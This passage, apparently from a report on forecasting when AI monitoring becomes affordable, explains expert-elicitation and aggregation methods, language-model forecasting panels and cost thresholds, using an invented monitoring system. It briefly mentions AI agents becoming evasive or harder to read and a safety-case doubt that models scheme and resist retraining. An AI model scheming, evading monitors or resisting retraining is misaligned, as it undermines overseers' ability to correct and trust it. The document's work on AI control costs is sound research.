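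Jackson and colleagues show how quickly these relationships multiply. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might move together, and a model with ten has 45. The formula for staged monitoring has five parameters (*a*, *p*, *b*, *q* and *h*), and asking for each of them in two different years makes ten. Most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Models make this assumption partly because some methods for turning experts' knowledge into probability distributions can handle only one quantity at a time, which Mikkola, Martin and colleagues list as an obstacle in their 2021 review of such methods, *Prior knowledge elicitation*.

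The effect on a cost forecast can be large. In the invented system, the stronger monitor adds *p* × *b* to the overhead, where *p* is the share of work escalated and *b* is the relative cost of examining it. With medians of 2% and 5, the product is 10%. Suppose an expert's 90% interval for each driver runs from a third of the median to three times the median, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two logarithms, the 90% interval for the product extends from the median divided by *F* to the median times *F*, where

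*F* = 3^√(2 + 2*ρ*).

| How *p* and *b* move together | *F* | 90% interval for the stronger monitor's overhead |
|---|---|---|
| In opposite directions (*ρ* = −0.8) | 2.0 | 5% to 20% |
| Independently (*ρ* = 0) | 4.7 | 2% to 47% |
| In the same direction (*ρ* = 0.8) | 8.0 | 1% to 80% |

The expert's answers about *p* and *b* are the same in every row. *ρ* could plausibly be positive or negative. If agents become harder to read, more of their work will look doubtful and each doubtful case will take longer to examine, so *p* and *b* will rise together. But if the stronger monitor becomes cheap, the developer may escalate more cases to it, and *p* will rise as *b* falls.

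Few engineers could give a value for *ρ*, but they can answer a conditional question such as "Suppose the escalation rate turns out to be 6%, the top of your range. What is your median for *b* now?" If the answer is still 5, the expert regards the drivers as independent. If it rises to 12, *ρ* is ln(12/5) / ln(3), or about 0.8. Ten such questions would cover every pair in the five-driver model. A ten-driver model would need 45, which would exhaust most panels, so the organisers should then ask only about pairs that make a large difference to the overhead.

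Experts should also be asked for the date directly, as a check. Each expert should give it before seeing any driver questions, so that those questions don't influence the answer. The organisers can then show the expert the date implied by their driver answers and let them revise either answer, recording the reason. If someone says 2031 but their driver answers imply 2028, they may have made a mistake, or they may know of a cost that the model leaves out.

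### Three ways the answers go wrong

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of numbers in front of people, then asked them to estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. This pull towards a number already in mind is called anchoring.

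Engineers know more about monitoring than the participants in Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment knew about the United Nations, but they may not know much more about escalation rates in 2028. A briefing that opens with OpenAI's 20% overhead could therefore easily pull their answers towards 20%. Leaving out published figures would waste information, so the organisers should present several together, including Anthropic's 1%, and explain why they differ. They should also ask for the low and high values before the median, so that the expert's first guess doesn't become an anchor for the range.

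Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested this with epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists. Even with a question format designed to reduce the problem, intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time contained it only 68% of the time. No one has made an equivalent measurement for people who forecast monitoring costs, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

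Small changes in wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, but they are 69 years apart. A cost study could detect such an effect by giving half the panel a differently worded version of an important question, such as "minutes per alert" for one half and "alerts per reviewer per day" for the other.

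The scale experts use to answer also matters. In the cybersecurity study, nine experts estimated how much AI would help attackers, and their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't go above 1. The relative cost of a human review is a quantity, so experts may well disagree widely about it. Escalation rates are shares, but small ones, so estimates of 1% and 5% look close together on a scale from 0 to 100 even though one implies five times the cost of the other. Showing experts a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances mean equal ratios, would help.

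### Four protocols

An elicitation protocol determines who speaks to whom and in what order. Mikkola and colleagues distinguish the expert, who knows the subject, from the facilitator, who knows how to run an elicitation. They note that an analyst often does both the facilitating and the statistics. Protocols differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and whether they have to agree.

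Delphi is the oldest. Lorenz and Fritz trace its principles to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
3. The experts answer again, and those far from the group explain why.
4. The organisers repeat the process until the answers stop changing or the planned rounds are over.

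In their Delphi experiment, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a stated amount. The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest in the first round, but only about twice the lowest by the end. The experiment showed that Delphi brings experts' estimates closer together, but nobody could check whether the estimates had become more accurate.

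The IDEA protocol keeps the separate rounds but lets the experts talk between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the version used in the cybersecurity study. Each expert first studies the whole model and the background material, then estimates every parameter alone, with a written rationale. The facilitator leads a discussion of the parameters on which the experts disagree most. The experts then make a second, private estimate, with no obligation to change their minds, and the analyst combines the results and returns them for comment. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which used the protocol with cybersecurity experts, the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence.

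IDEA also breaks each estimate into four questions to reduce overconfidence. The facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and the best estimate, and then how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. An expert might say that the overhead will be between 4% and 20%, most likely 8%, and be 60% sure of the range. The analyst stretches it to a standard level, here 90%, by multiplying each distance from the best estimate by 90/60:

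lower end = 8 − (8 − 4) × 1.5 = 2%

upper end = 8 + (20 − 8) × 1.5 = 26%.

This simple rule can produce impossible costs. If the lowest plausible value had been 3% and the expert were only 50% sure, the lower end would be −1%. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale avoids this and gives a lower end of about 1.4%.

The Sheffield framework, SHELF, which Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed, ends with a single distribution agreed on by the group. The experts train on practice questions and read a shared dossier of evidence. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median, and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's numbers and displays the curves together for discussion. Finally, the group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion, and the facilitator fits a curve to that.

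Quartiles are easier to judge than extreme quantiles, because the expert only has to keep dividing a range into two equally likely parts. But the organisers must then get the 5th and 95th percentiles from a fitted curve. If the median is 8% and the quartiles are 5% and 13%, a curve that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale gives about 2.5% and 26%. A different curve through the same points would give different extremes, so the facilitator should read the values back to the experts and ask whether they believe them.

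In Roger Cooke's classical model, an interviewer asks each expert for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, both for the unknown quantities and for a set of seed questions whose answers the analyst can check. The experts don't have to discuss the questions or agree on the answers. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5% quantile, nine between the 5% quantile and the median, nine between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above the 95% quantile. The analyst scores each expert on how closely the results match this pattern and how narrow the ranges are, then uses the scores to weight the experts' answers when combining them.

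Good seed questions resemble the real ones. The organisers could run an open-weight monitor on a test workload, keep the results to themselves, and ask the experts what share of sessions it escalated. They could also ask what a named class of model will cost per million tokens in three months. Knowledge of prices is easier to check, but it may reveal little about how well an expert can judge reviewers' workloads.

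Secrecy probably matters most when choosing between these protocols for estimating monitoring costs. In SHELF, experts explain their numbers to one another and reach agreement, which is difficult when they work for rival developers, and company lawyers may forbid it. Cooke's interviews are private, but an engineer who has misread a question may never find out. A workable compromise would follow IDEA's two rounds, replace the open discussion with unsigned written comments as in Delphi, and add Cooke's seed questions.

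### A Delphi panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues used a variant of Delphi to put probabilities on doubts about a safety case for the claim that an AI system could not help with serious cyberattacks. Two of the doubts were that cyber risks might outpace the monitoring meant to detect them and that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down.

Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the entire panel and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a technology futurist. Each copy gave a probability, and the program calculated the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the standard deviation was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, every copy received a summary of the round, including the individual answers, and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average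 that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

The researchers first tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus community on these questions, although the community's forecasts could draw on months of later news. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities, which can improve calibration without adding information. A forecaster who says 30% for every question is perfectly calibrated if 30% of the events happen, but doesn't help predict which ones will.

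On the safety case, the panel gave seven of the eight doubts a probability between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, that models scheme and resist retraining, 19%. Over ten repetitions, the results varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage over human panels, and it does help others reproduce the result. But 50 copies of one model share the same training data and many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. Giving more weight to copies that rarely change their answers may also favor those that fail to change them when they should.

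The training cutoff also caused problems. The panel differed most from Metaculus on questions about political and organisational developments, where recent news matters. A panel forecasting costs would have the same problem with prices, because a model trained before a large price cut would start from the old price unless the organisers supplied the new one.

Combining the probabilities created a further difficulty. Barrett and colleagues took a small piece of the safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated how certain each would have to be for 95% confidence in that piece. If the components are independent and equally certain, the answer is 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in claims about future behaviour. They also question the assumption of independence, since the same team and budget may support several components.

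Cost models have the same hidden dependence, but they don't need near-certainty about every part. An overestimated escalation rate can partly offset an underestimated review time, whereas a safety case whose claims must all be true can fail because of one doubtful component.

Language models probably could not replace engineers on a cost panel. The cybersecurity study used both human experts and experts simulated by language models, and the two groups gave similar probabilities. For quantities, which make up much of a cost forecast, the models often gave much lower figures than the people did and were more certain, especially about more capable AI. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the models making the estimates belong to the same family of systems as those being assessed.

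A simulated panel could still help before the real one meets. If 50 copies interpret a draft question in three different ways, the organisers can rewrite it before using up any of the engineers' time.

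## Combining the answers of a few experts

A forecaster who has interviewed five experts has five answers and needs one forecast. In the invented monitoring system, the overhead is 15.1% today and reaches a 10% threshold after ln(2.02) / ln(*k*) years, where *k* is the factor by which the monitors' cost falls each year relative to the agent's. Suppose the five experts give these values for *k*:

| Expert | Yearly decline factor | Years to a 10% overhead |
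|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| B | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| D | 2 | 1.0 |
| E | 4 | 0.5 |

There are several reasonable ways to turn these answers into one date, and the results differ by almost a factor of three.

| Rule | Years to a 10% overhead |
|---|---|
| Average the five dates | 2.9 |
| Average the five factors (1.96), then calculate the date | 1.0 |
| Average the logarithms of the factors (equivalent to a factor of 1.74), then calculate the date | 1.3 |
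| Take the median | 1.7 |
| Drop expert A and average the other four dates | 1.8 |

Averaging the dates gives A the most influence, because a small decline factor means a very long wait. If A said 1.05 instead of 1.1, A's date would move from 7.4 years to 14.4 and the average from 2.9 to 4.3. If A said 1, meaning no decline, the average would be infinite. Averaging the factors gives E the most influence, because E's answer of 4 is far above the others. The median is the same whether the forecaster takes the middle factor or the middle date, and it does not depend on how extreme A and E are.

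The average also depends on who takes part. If A changed jobs and missed next year's survey, the average wait would drop by more than a year even if nothing about monitoring had changed. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes the same problem in surveys of inflation forecasts, where the combined uncertainty can change because a forecaster with unusual views joins or leaves. A repeated cost survey should compare only the experts who answered both times, or show the result with and without the newcomers.

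Statistical theory doesn't identify one correct rule for combining experts' answers. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviews the methods and finds no consensus on the best one. It also reports that, in earlier research, elaborate methods performed only slightly better than a simple average.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

So far each expert has given a single number. When experts give whole distributions, the forecaster can average either their probabilities or their quantiles. Averaging probabilities, also called a linear pool, uses the formula

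*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*x*),

where *F*ᵢ(*x*) is expert *i*'s probability that the quantity is below *x*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, each *w* is 1/*n*. Averaging quantiles uses

*Q*(*r*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*r*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*r*),

where *Q*ᵢ(*r*) is expert *i*'s quantile for the probability *r*, so *Q*ᵢ(0.5) is the median.

Suppose two experts disagree about the overhead of monitoring in 2028, and both of their distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

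| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Second expert | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Average of probabilities | 2.3% | 8.9% | 34% |
| Average of quantiles | 6% | 12% | 24% |

Averaging the quantiles gives a 5% chance that the overhead will be below 6%, although the first expert puts that chance at 83%. Averaging the probabilities gives 42%, halfway between the two experts' estimates. This keeps both opinions in the forecast, whereas averaging the quantiles produces a compromise that neither expert holds.

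*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reproduces a short proof that averaging quantiles gives narrower ranges. The slope of a quantile curve is 1 divided by the probability density, so the curve rises slowly where an expert has concentrated a lot of probability. Averaging two quantile curves averages their slopes, so the combined density is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at the matching quantiles. Harmonic means stay close to the smaller number. For 0.01 and 0.99, the harmonic mean is about 0.02, while the ordinary mean is 0.5.

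In 33 professional studies that asked experts questions with checkable answers, this narrowness hurt accuracy. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 18 of the studies. Colson and Cooke note that averaging quantiles is popular because it is easy to compute.

A linear pool can have the opposite fault of being too wide. McAndrew and colleagues cite a mathematical result that this always happens when the individual forecasts are well calibrated. But most experts are not well calibrated. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. The extra width may therefore correct for experts' overconfidence, which makes a linear pool the safer default for a small cost panel.

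Forecasters can also combine distributions by taking the median, but this can hide a risk that only one expert has noticed. Suppose five experts give chances of 0%, 0%, 0%, 5% and 60% that monitoring will still be too expensive in ten years. The average is 13% and the median is 0%. If the expert who said 60% has seen an internal plan to let agents work for weeks at a time, taking the median ignores the panel's most useful answer.

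### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weighting gives an expert who is usually wrong as much influence as one who is usually right. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer seed questions.

The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answers fall into them with probabilities *p* of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Let *s* be the share of true answers that actually fell into each bin and *N* the number of seed questions. The mismatch is

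*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst looks it up in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose results match the expected shares exactly has a *T* of 0 and a *C* of 1.

The information score *I* rewards narrow ranges. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this interval that a bin covers, then

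*I* = the sum over the four bins of *p* ln(*p*/*r*), averaged over the seed questions.

On a question with an interval from 0% to 40%, an expert with quantiles of 2%, 8% and 30% scores 0.32, and one with quantiles of 6%, 8% and 12% scores 1.48.

An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I* if *C* is above a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the seed questions.

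Now suppose a careful expert scores 0.32 for information and an overconfident one scores 1.48. Of 20 true answers, 4 fall outside the careful expert's 90% ranges and 8 fall outside the overconfident expert's. For each expert, half of these misses are above the range and half are below, and the remaining answers are split evenly around the medians.

| | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
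| True answers in the four bins | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| *T* | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score *C* | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score *I* | 0.32 | 1.48 |
| Weight if both pass the cut-off | 96% | 4% |

The overconfident expert has more than four times the careful expert's information score but only a hundredth of the calibration score, so the careful expert gets almost all the weight. This changes the forecast of the crossing date. If the careful expert is B from the panel, with a factor of 1.2, and the overconfident one is E, with a factor of 4, only E expects monitoring to become affordable within two years. The combined chance of that is 50% with equal weights and 4% with performance weights.

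### Do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same 33 studies, which ran between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When they scored the combined forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study.

A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights. The quantities of interest are rarely observed, so Colson and Cooke split the seed questions instead. They calculated weights from 80% of the questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and averaged the scores over all such splits. Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this uneven would be about 0.001.

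Performance weighting had the advantage because it produced narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, its forecasts had about double the information score of the equal-weight forecasts, but only about 75% of the calibration score. A company choosing between two monitoring designs might accept worse calibration for narrower ranges, because a very wide forecast wouldn't help it choose. A regulator who would have to withdraw a rule if the true cost fell outside the forecast range has more reason to prefer equal weights.

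Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. In 2008, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and recalculated the weights. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Eggstaff and colleagues later ran a much larger analysis, which compared the medians of the combined forecasts. Colson and Cooke report that the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of its 75 million test predictions. Those predictions come from repeatedly dividing the same few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million separate forecasts.

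*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke's early comparisons judged the methods on the same seed questions that set the weights, and by the same score, calibration times information. Colson and Cooke split the questions to avoid reusing them, but they still used that score. Their test sets were also tiny, since a fifth of 7 to 17 questions is only one to three questions per split. Cooke also invented the method being tested, so an independent test with a different score would be more convincing.

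Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes that critics have also found the weights sensitive to the choice of seed questions. Calleo adds that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent, but their answers often depend on a common cause. Suppose an organiser asks experts to forecast the prices of ten language models in three months' time, and a price war then breaks out. All ten prices may fall below the experts' 5% quantiles, and even a well-calibrated expert would get a very low calibration score because of one event.

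In Calleo's simulations, a test based on the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, but the conclusions about individual experts varied with how Calleo modelled the dependence between the questions.

A simple correction is to use the equivalent number of independent questions in the formula for *T*. If the 20 questions in the example are equivalent to 12 independent ones, the careful expert's weight falls from 96% to 75%, and the chance of affordability within two years rises from 4% to 25%. Adding more questions of the same kind may not help much. Calleo shows that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is equivalent to more than about 15 independent questions.

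### Too few known costs for seed questions

Performance weights are especially hard to use for monitoring costs because seed questions need answers that the organisers can check. Developers have published only a few overheads and escalation rates, and the specialists on the panel will probably have read them. An engineer may remember that Anthropic's live trial escalated 5.5% of traffic without having good judgement about an unfamiliar system.

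*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which applied Cooke's method to foodborne diseases, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts reply but becomes known later. For monitoring, the organisers could ask about a figure that a developer has promised to publish, as well as about the results of their own tests of an open-weight monitor. Waiting for the answers delays the forecast, but the organisers can publish an equal-weight version first and reweight it once the answers are known.

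*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that more seed questions give better estimates of calibration and informativeness. If the careful and overconfident experts had answered 10 questions instead of 20, with the same proportions in each bin, their calibration scores would be 0.83 and 0.10, and the careful expert's weight would be 64% instead of 96%. With only three or four questions, even good ones, the weights would depend mainly on luck.

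Questions about token prices are easy to add, but they reveal little about how well an expert judges review times. With fewer than about ten varied and relevant seed questions, organisers should probably weight the experts equally and use the scores only to find people who misunderstood the format. With more questions, they can publish both the equal-weighted and the score-weighted forecasts. The choice of weights matters only if the two forecasts give very different dates, in which case readers should know which experts cause the difference.

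### Running whole distributions through the model

Monte Carlo simulation carries the experts' distributions through the cost model in four steps:

1. Pick an expert at random, with a probability equal to that expert's weight.
2. Draw a value for each driver from that expert's distributions.
3. Calculate the overhead for every future year and record when it first reaches the threshold.
4. Repeat, for example, 10,000 times, and count how many runs have crossed the threshold by each year.

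Picking an expert first produces a linear pool of the five opinions. It also prevents a run from mixing answers that rest on different assumptions, such as a high escalation rate from an expert who expects evasive agents and a short review time from one who expects simple agents. If different experts answered the questions about different drivers, the forecaster must draw the values separately and specify by hand how the drivers are related.

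The forecaster also has to choose what type of curve to fit to each expert's quantiles. Jackson and colleagues describe a risk-modelling method that uses beta distributions for probabilities. Beta distributions stay between 0 and 1, so they also suit the share of work that a monitor escalates. Review times can't be negative but have no upper limit, so a bell curve on a logarithmic scale suits them better.

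The next table shows the simulation's results for the panel's decline factors. In the middle column, each expert is certain of their factor. In the last column, each expert's 90% range runs from their factor divided by 1.64 to their factor multiplied by 1.64. Expert C's range, for example, is about 0.9 to 2.5. A value below 1 means that monitoring becomes more expensive relative to the agent. To keep the example simple, each run uses the same factor in every year and leaves the cost of human review at 5%.

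| Overhead reaches 10% | Experts certain of their factors | Experts uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 20% | 34% |
| Within 2 years | 60% | 59% |
| Within 4 years | 80% | 73% |
| Within 8 years | 100% | 79% |
| Never | 0% | 15% |

Adding uncertainty barely changes the chance that the overhead reaches 10% within two years, but it makes both very early and very late dates more likely. In 15% of the runs, the overhead never reaches 10%, so the average date is infinite. The median is still finite, at about a year and a half, but it doesn't show how many runs never reach 10%. A forecaster should therefore publish the probability of reaching 10% by each year, and the probability of never reaching it.

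AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives similar advice about surveys on when advanced AI will arrive. It recommends reporting at least two points on the combined distribution, instead of only the median year, and showing how much the experts disagree. In the survey it discusses, the middle half of experts gave chances of automation by 2103 ranging from 25% to 100%. For the invented panel, a forecaster could report a 59% chance of affordability within two years and add that individual experts' estimates range from 20% to almost 100%.

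The total variance in a panel's forecasts is the average variance within each expert's own distribution plus the variance between the experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both parts in a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly questions about AI capabilities, adoption and effects. Across all the questions that let experts state a range, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement between them for 51%. Publishing only the spread of the experts' medians would therefore have left out about half of the variation.

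In the invented panel, disagreement between experts accounts for 71% of the variance in the logarithm of the decline factor. For it to account for half, each expert's range would have to run from the stated factor divided by 2.1 to the factor multiplied by 2.1. Murphy and colleagues did not ask about the cost of safety techniques, so there is no particular reason to expect disagreement to account for half the variance in a monitoring study. But a share far from half would be worth checking, because experts who disagree a lot while each giving a narrow range are probably overconfident.

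### How much a small panel can show

Suppose the five experts are a random sample from everyone qualified to answer, and they answer independently. Each has a probability of 1/2 of being below the median of that wider population. All five are below it with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, and all five are above it with the same probability. The range of the five answers therefore contains the population's median with probability

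1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 93.75%.

Five people's answers can thus tell us a surprising amount about what experts in general think, but the range here, from half a year to 7.4 years, is too wide for most planning. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer is narrower, at 1.0 to 3.9 years, but has only a 62.5% chance of containing the median for all experts. Both ranges estimate expert opinion, and the whole field may be wrong about the true date.

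The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If every answer has the same variance and every pair of answers has a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* answers is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in each answer comes from something the experts share, such as the same published price trend. Ten such experts carry the information of 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred would carry the information of just under 2, because no number of experts can average away an error that they all make.

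Experts on a cost panel may agree because they share sources. If eight out of ten put the overhead near 20%, all eight may have started from OpenAI's published figure. Organisers can check by asking each expert where their number came from. Eight answers based on that figure deserve little more confidence than one. Three similar answers from people who ran different systems at different companies are stronger evidence. Adding one expert from a new company may therefore improve the estimate more than adding five from a company already on the panel.

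Even a large survey can also leave only a few experts answering each question. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to a survey covering 105 areas of AI safety research, and 53 of them rated areas. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so an area received about five assessments on average. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's average rating for importance by its average rating for tractability, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Tractability meant how much progress $10 million could buy.

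The area with the highest score, research into how abilities emerge as models grow, had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. All three importance ratings were 5 and the mean tractability rating was 4.25, which gave a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of the importance ratings had been a 4, the score would have been 19.8 and the area would have dropped to third place. The fourth-placed area, oversight and monitoring of agents, had nine ratings on each scale, so its position is better supported than that of the top area. O'Brien and colleagues excluded areas with two or fewer ratings on either scale and describe the results as directional. A cost study that asks engineers only about the cost drivers they know would face the same problem, and should publish the number of answers behind every input.

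### Language models as extra panellists

Language models would be an inexpensive way to enlarge a panel. Lorenz and Fritz built a Delphi process in which models play both the experts and the mediator who summarises their answers. Each panel has five members with different roles, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The reported runs cost about $530 in total. A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months.

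The researchers' main test used quantities with known values, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for using the average of the visible results as the estimate. The correlation between estimates and true values was at least 0.91 on every benchmark.

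Lorenz and Fritz also checked why the panels did well. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels were using knowledge about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers. Memory of published results could not explain the accuracy, because the models made errors about three to four times as large when asked to recall one benchmark's results without any context.

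The panels' stated uncertainty was much worse than their estimates. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, but a cost simulation needs ranges that can be read that way. Anyone using such a panel should ask for explicit quantiles and test them with seed questions, as with human experts.

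The models were also compared with two groups of people who had estimated how likely an attacker with a language model's help was to develop working malware. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from one group's by only 5.0. The models did less well on quantities without an upper limit. The median estimate of how many attackers the most capable AI would produce, starting from a baseline of 10, was 30 for the human panel, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. A monitoring forecast contains several quantities without an upper limit. It also has to look years ahead, and the panels in a sea-level study disagreed most when they did that.

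The panellists were far from independent. In the first round of a study on ransomware, which locks a victim's files to extort payment, answers differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between roles played by the same model and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the panellists read the mediator's summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. Giving one model five roles therefore adds much less variety than using another model.

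Different models can make the same mistake. The ransomware study asked for the average ransom, and its briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts gave the average among victims who pay, but four of the five members in each of the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

Discussion made this worse for the Opus panel. The only member who had started from the intended figure cut their estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others were much lower. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten panellists started within 6% of $550,000. A forecaster who had counted the original answers as eight independent votes would have been very confident in an estimate based on a misreading.

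For a cost panel, it would be safer to average the answers from each model first, then give each model at most one vote. Suppose five copies of one model join the invented panel and all give a decline factor of 2. The average crossing date moves from 2.9 years to 2.0 if each copy counts as an expert, but only to 2.6 if the five copies share one vote.

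## What counts as affordable

The crossing date is as sensitive to the affordability threshold as it is to the cost of monitoring. In the invented system, overhead is 15.1% today. Human review takes up 5 percentage points of any threshold, and the automated monitors have to fit into the rest. A 10% threshold leaves 5 points for the monitors, and if their cost halves every year, the crossing date is one year away. A 7.5% threshold leaves 2.5 points and moves the date to two years away, as would doubling the monitors' cost at the 10% threshold. For a developer who accepts 20%, monitoring is already affordable.

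The affordability threshold depends on profit margins, competitors, customers and laws, so nobody can find it by studying monitors. Two developers with identical systems may have very different thresholds.

### Able, willing or required to pay

A developer's ability to pay is the highest overhead at which it can still afford to run the system. If it spends $100 on compute for a service it sells for $130, and has no other expenses, it breaks even at an overhead of 30%. It could afford a higher overhead by raising prices, which SiliconANGLE suggests OpenAI may eventually have to do because of its 20% overhead.

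Compute may be a tighter limit than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. A developer in that position gives up sales when it uses compute for monitoring. At the prices above, $20 of compute spent on monitors could have earned $26.

However, inference for customers may be a small part of a developer's compute. Gan calculates from the same filing that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Making that inference 20% more expensive would raise total compute spending by at most 5.4%.

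Willingness to pay is the highest overhead a developer would choose to accept, and it varies with the customer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects government and enterprise buyers to be more risk averse than consumers, who often know less about a product's safety. A forecaster therefore needs a separate threshold for each market.

Without a legal requirement, the threshold is the lower of what the developer can pay and what it is willing to pay. If a rule requires the technique at any cost and the developer obeys, only its ability to pay matters. Suppose the hypothetical developer is willing to pay 8% and able to pay 30%. Without the rule, it adopts monitoring in 1.8 years; with the rule, it does so on the day the rule takes effect.

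Weaker rules fall in between. A fine of 3% of the agent's running cost, if it were certain to be imposed, would raise the developer's threshold from 8% to 11% and bring the date forward to nine months from now. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* says there is little political support for safety mandates in the United States and proposes incentives such as tax credits. A credit lowers the cost instead of raising the threshold. If it refunded 40% of monitoring costs, today's 15.1% would become 9.1%, and the cost would fall to the developer's 8% limit in about three months.

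### When developers compete

How much a developer will pay also depends on its rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who race to build an AI system and divide their compute between performance and safety. Each developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*),

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute it spends on each, *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and *α* and *β* set how quickly the returns diminish. The value of *θ* determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is expressed as odds, so *s* = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance that this developer causes no disaster.

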